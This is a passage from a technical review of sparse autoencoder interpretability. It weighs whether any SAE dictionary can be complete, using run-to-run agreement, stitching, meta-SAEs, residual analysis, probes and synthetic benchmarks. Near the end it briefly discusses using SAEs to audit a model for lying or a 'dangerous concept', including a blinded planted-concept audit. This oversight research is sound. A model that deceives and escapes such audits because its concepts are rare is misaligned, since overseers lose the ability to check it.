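The new loss in temporal SAEs made some latents steadier and more closely tied to the subject of a text, but it didn't make the average latent easier to describe. When a language model described each latent and then predicted where it would be active, the average score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.83 for temporal, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the temporal SAE scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.85 of BatchTopK.

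In a more convincing demonstration, researchers would use a new design to find a concept that nobody had chosen in advance, and edit the activations to confirm that the network uses it. They would then search for the concept in a standard SAE with the same number of latents, L0 and training data. They would have to look for groups of latents as well as single ones, and check whether a probe could still read the concept from the SAE's reconstruction. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

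## Whether one general-purpose dictionary can be complete, and how to check

Each of the designs described so far helps with some arrangements of concepts, and none has done best on every test. This suggests an argument against a universal SAE, meaning one architecture that is adequate for every kind of concept:

1. An SAE can give a concept its own latent only if the concept's activations suit the SAE's encoder and training objective.
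2. Networks arrange their concepts in several different ways.
3. No single architecture suits all of these arrangements.
4. Therefore, every architecture will fail to give some concepts their own latent.

The first premise is well supported. Costa and Tolooshams found that even small changes to the encoder, such as adding a bias or giving it its own weights, change which atoms an SAE learns. The second premise is also fairly well supported, since networks seem to store some concepts along single directions and others along circles or twisting curves.

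The third premise is the weakest, because it covers every possible architecture, while researchers have tested perhaps a dozen. The argument fails without it, since the first two premises don't rule out an architecture that suits several arrangements at once. SpaDE, for example, isolated clusters at different distances and clusters of different dimension. Even if the conclusion is true, an SAE might miss one concept in a thousand or half of them.

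### Replies to the argument

Someone who accepts all three premises could still train several SAEs and pool their latents. A concept that a ReLU SAE can't isolate might have its own latent in a TopK SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It compares nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting points. Each had 32,768 latents, and about 35% of these had no match in any of the other eight SAEs, so the pool contained roughly 100,000 latents found only once. Since the nine SAEs had the same architecture, pooling them can't make up for a weakness of that architecture, and SAEs of different types might well disagree even more.

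Pooling also adds false entries. If one SAE has a latent for dogs and another has a latent for dogs other than labradors, the pool contains both, although the second may be a product of the training objective. The pooled latents also no longer add up to the activation, because the sum of nine good reconstructions is nine times the activation. Someone would have to choose which latents to keep, which would require knowing which ones correspond to the network's concepts.

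Another reply is to build a more flexible SAE. This takes more computation and gives training more ways to fit the data without finding the network's concepts. Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-step encoder with one that takes five steps. Of their four designs, this one had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia-160M, but the set of active latents also varied most between training runs.

One could also count a concept as found if a group of latents matches it. This weakens the link between the first premise and the conclusion, because a concept without its own latent may still have a matching group. But an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 5.9 trillion groups of three, and some of them will match almost any small set of labelled inputs by chance, so a researcher would have to choose the group using one set of inputs and test it on another.

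All three replies make it more likely that the result includes a given concept, but they also make it harder to tell which latents or groups are concepts. None of them includes a rule for when to stop adding SAEs, layers or groups. Such a rule would require a way to detect missing concepts without a list of the true ones.

### Agreement between training runs

If the network has one correct set of concepts and an SAE finds all of them, a second training run should find the same set. To compare two runs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

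Two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, using activations from Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of this latent predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, so the second run had apparently missed something that the first had found.

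The overlap between two SAEs gives too low an estimate of the total number of latents. The estimate uses the method by which ecologists work out the size of an animal population, marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each and an overlap of 42% suggest a total of about 78,000, but the nine SAEs had already found more than that. The method assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, whereas some latents appear in every run and others hardly ever do. The number of latents found in only one SAE also fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that approaches zero.

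Part of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations and compared the smaller runs with the largest. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million, even though reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the largest run. But too little training can't explain all of the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and most latents still differed.

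Ghosh and colleagues prove that a training run on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same latents as a run on all of it, under four conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, the sampled data must represent the whole, training must reach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents, which is called identifiability. Without identifiability, two runs that each reach a best solution can learn different latents, however much data they have.

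Nelson and colleagues point out that identifiability applies to codes as well as atoms. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents. For example, take three atoms in a plane at 0°, 30° and 60°, with up to two active at a time. The codes (0, 1, 0) and (0.58, 0, 0.58) both exactly reconstruct an activation of length 1 at 30°. Two SAEs with these same three atoms could therefore have no active latents in common on this input.

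Agreement between SAEs trained from different random starting points would show that the result doesn't depend on the starting point, which Nelson and colleagues call a "bare minimum" requirement. It wouldn't show that the dictionary is complete. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs, but it returns too few of them. Two SAEs with the same encoder and objective can miss the same concepts or distort them in the same way. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, yet the L1 penalty also makes a dog latent fail to activate on labradors. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that finding the same latent across runs doesn't confirm what it means.

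Disagreement between SAEs doesn't prove that concepts are missing either, because two SAEs may cover the same curve with different latents. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that change between runs add little to the reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. If so, much of the disagreement would come from how each SAE divides up a subspace, though the latent for court citations looks more like a real omission.

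### Dictionaries of different sizes

Comparing a small dictionary with a larger one can show what the small one lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the transferred latent improves the reconstruction, it probably carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE now represents it twice.

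Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, latents whose atoms had a similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with an SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

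The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. But a new latent isn't always a new concept. Suppose a small SAE covers a circle with three latents, one active at a time, and a larger SAE uses six. Each of the three extra latents points 60° away from its nearest neighbours in the small SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5. The extra latents would count as new and would improve the reconstruction, although both SAEs represent the same circle.

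Finding no new latents in a larger dictionary would suggest that further growth of the same kind had stopped helping. But the dictionary could still lack concepts that the shared encoder can't isolate at any size. Growth was still helping the SAEs for GPT-2 small, where the squared error fell from 1.21 to 1.14 when the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 latents.

A larger dictionary can also add combinations of concepts that the smaller one already had, such as "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square", because a sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two. To look for these, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start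 with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, compared with an expected 10% or so for random directions, so the atoms clearly share components. Many of those components also resembled atoms from smaller SAEs, so the researchers conclude that large dictionaries combine the units of small ones.

Peng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar observations. One latent in their 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their 131,072-latent SAE had separate latents for these, so they treat the smaller SAE's latent as a combination and the larger SAE's latents as the basic units.

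The two groups may be describing SAEs with different limits on sparsity. As the dictionaries for GPT-2 small grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, L0 stayed between 42 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, and they argue that too few active latents force an SAE to learn combinations. In their SAEs, the median cosine similarity between atoms for different word prefixes was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and k = 64, and 0.008 with 131,072 latents and k = 128. Training meta-SAEs on large dictionaries with different L0 could test this explanation. If the variance the meta-SAEs explain falls towards the level for random directions as L0 rises, too much sparsity caused the combinations.

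Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they say the natural next step is to study the activations inside language models. In their largest SAEs for two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched across the models, with activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can also look for missing concepts in the residual. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* how much of the residual a linear map can predict from the activation. If an SAE lacks a latent for a concept with direction w, the residual contains w multiplied by the concept's strength. A fixed matrix can extract this part from the activation if w is nearly perpendicular to the other directions present.

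A linear map can't accurately predict some other errors from the activation. Suppose an SAE approximates each point on a circle with the nearest of twelve atoms. The error changes direction each time the activation passes an atom or the boundary between two atoms, so the best linear map explains only about 2% of the error's variance. An error that a linear map can predict therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing a direction, while one it can't predict might come from a curved concept or from the encoder.

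Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps from activations to SAE error, using 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, which is the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. The predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from the activation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the tendency of SAEs to make activations too short doesn't fully explain the result.

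At the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries with the same L0 reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. If this continues, enlarging the dictionary will keep adding missing directions but will not remove the nonlinear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat. With the same dictionary and number of active latents, a better search for the codes reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

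Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the residual. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer directions still to be learned. But the gap is small, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear part still explained about two fifths of its variance.

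When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions also improved, roughly in proportion to that part's size. The residual therefore contains structure that the model uses, but this doesn't show how many concepts the dictionary is missing or which ones.

A residual with no structure would show that the reconstruction preserves everything that varies noticeably in the test data, but not that each concept has its own latent. The check also misses rare concepts, because one that occurs once in a million tokens would probably not appear among 247,000 activations.

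### Probes for known concepts

A more direct check is to choose a concept that people can label and compare how well a probe on the activation, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and the best single latent detect it. If a probe detects the concept in the activation but not in the reconstruction, the SAE has lost it. If only the single latent fails, the concept may be spread over a group of latents.

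SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a test in which a classifier may use only a few latents. Scores on this test barely depend on which dictionary an SAE has learned. The four designs that Nelson and colleagues tested on Pythia-160M scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although they differed greatly in how well their training runs agreed. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million activations did about as well with a single latent as those trained on 500 million, even in the case where only 2% of the latents closely matched. Different dictionaries can apparently work equally well for the concepts in such tests.

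That may be because the tested concepts are easy ones. A modest random sample would be informative. If an SAE lacked 1% of all concepts, a random sample of 300 would include none of the missing ones only about 5% of the time, so finding all 300 would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are missing. In a network with a million concepts, nearly 10,000 could still be missing. But nobody can draw a random sample without a list of all the concepts, and the ones people think of testing are likely to be common and easy to name.

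Testing whole families of concepts reduces this problem somewhat, because a family includes members that nobody would have picked. Peng and colleagues used word prefixes, places and biological species, each arranged from broad to narrow. They chose the best latent and cutoff on one set of inputs and measured F1 on another. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the highest average scores at every level. This supports their claim that large dictionaries can keep both broad and narrow concepts, but only for families that people already knew how to arrange.

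### Synthetic data with known answers

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true concepts, so they can count how many an SAE recovers. But the result depends on how well the data suit the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests by Chen and colleagues with 128 true concepts, in which a concept counted as recovered only if an atom had a similarity of at least 0.9 to it. TopK recovered 98.4% of the concepts with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. The method Chen and colleagues proposed recovered all of them when its target frequencies covered those in the data, and 3.9% when they didn't.

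Nelson and colleagues ran the same four designs on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M. The synthetic activations had 768 dimensions and came from 4,096 random directions, and each SAE had 4,096 latents. The first design was TopK, and the second was AbsTopK, which allows negative codes. The third added a penalty that pushes atoms towards right angles when their latents are active together, and the fourth used both this penalty and the five-step encoder. The table gives the squared error and the overlap between two runs, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

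| Design | Error, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data the five-step encoder solved the problem almost perfectly, but on Pythia-160M its results varied the most between runs. Nelson and colleagues think training is the obstacle, since the encoder is clearly flexible enough. Pythia's activations may instead have no single sparse description that every run could find.

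The test also favoured AbsTopK because the synthetic concepts could have negative strengths. A TopK SAE needs two latents for each such concept, or 8,192 in all, but it had only 4,096. The benchmark's design thus illustrates the first premise of the argument against a universal SAE.

Passing a synthetic test shows that an SAE can recover concepts arranged like those in the test data. Failing on data that suit the SAE is more informative, because a real network is unlikely to be easier. But a synthetic test can't measure how many concepts an SAE has missed in a particular network. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat recovery as measurable only where researchers have specified the structure to be recovered. For language models, researchers have to test the proposed meaning of each latent instead.

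### Whether completeness is the right goal

None of these checks can certify that a dictionary is complete, but some uses of SAEs don't need a complete one. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting it or steering a model with it, from tasks that look for unknown concepts, such as finding out what biases a model's answers. They argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts, and that SAEs remain powerful tools for finding unknown ones.

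Results on known concepts fit this view. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference in activations between languages scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In another comparison, SAE-based classifiers lost much of their apparent advantage when classifiers using the original activations had an equally good way to combine tokens.

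There is little reason to expect an SAE to beat a method trained on labelled examples when those are available. But a researcher who doesn't know what to look for needs a list of candidates, which an SAE can provide. *Position* gives examples such as finding concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict health outcomes. A discovery can be useful even if the dictionary lacks half of the network's concepts, and the researcher can confirm it with a probe or an intervention that doesn't rely on the SAE.

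Paulo and Belrose write that many researchers hope to list all of a model's features, which might let them check safety claims, such as that the model will never lie. To support that claim, the list must contain every concept that could play a part in lying, because even one missing concept could be the one that leads the model to lie.

An incomplete dictionary can still provide evidence that a model lacks a concept, if we know how likely the dictionary would be to include that concept if the model had it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous concept, and that if it does, an SAE has a 60% chance of giving the concept a latent that inspectors would recognise. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the model has the concept falls to about 4%. With a 99% chance of detection, it would fall to about 0.1%. Completeness also matters in audits for unknown biases, because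 a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence when the dictionary is likely to miss concepts.

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg worked on both *Position* and the theory that larger dictionaries recover more of a network's basic concepts. The two are compatible, because a dictionary can be useful for discovery now and become more complete later. But the theory predicts that SAEs recover the most common concepts first. A concept that the network uses only in rare cases of deception would be among the last to get a latent, unless the training data contained many examples of it.

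Researchers could estimate the chance of detecting a concept by planting some in a real network. They would fine-tune a language model on a few hundred invented facts and rules of varying frequency, and confirm by intervention that the model uses them. A second group that didn't know what had been planted would then train SAEs and report the concepts they found. The share of planted concepts they reported would reflect how well people searched the dictionary as well as what it contained. This share might overestimate the chance of detecting other concepts, because fine-tuning could store new concepts more separately than ordinary training does.
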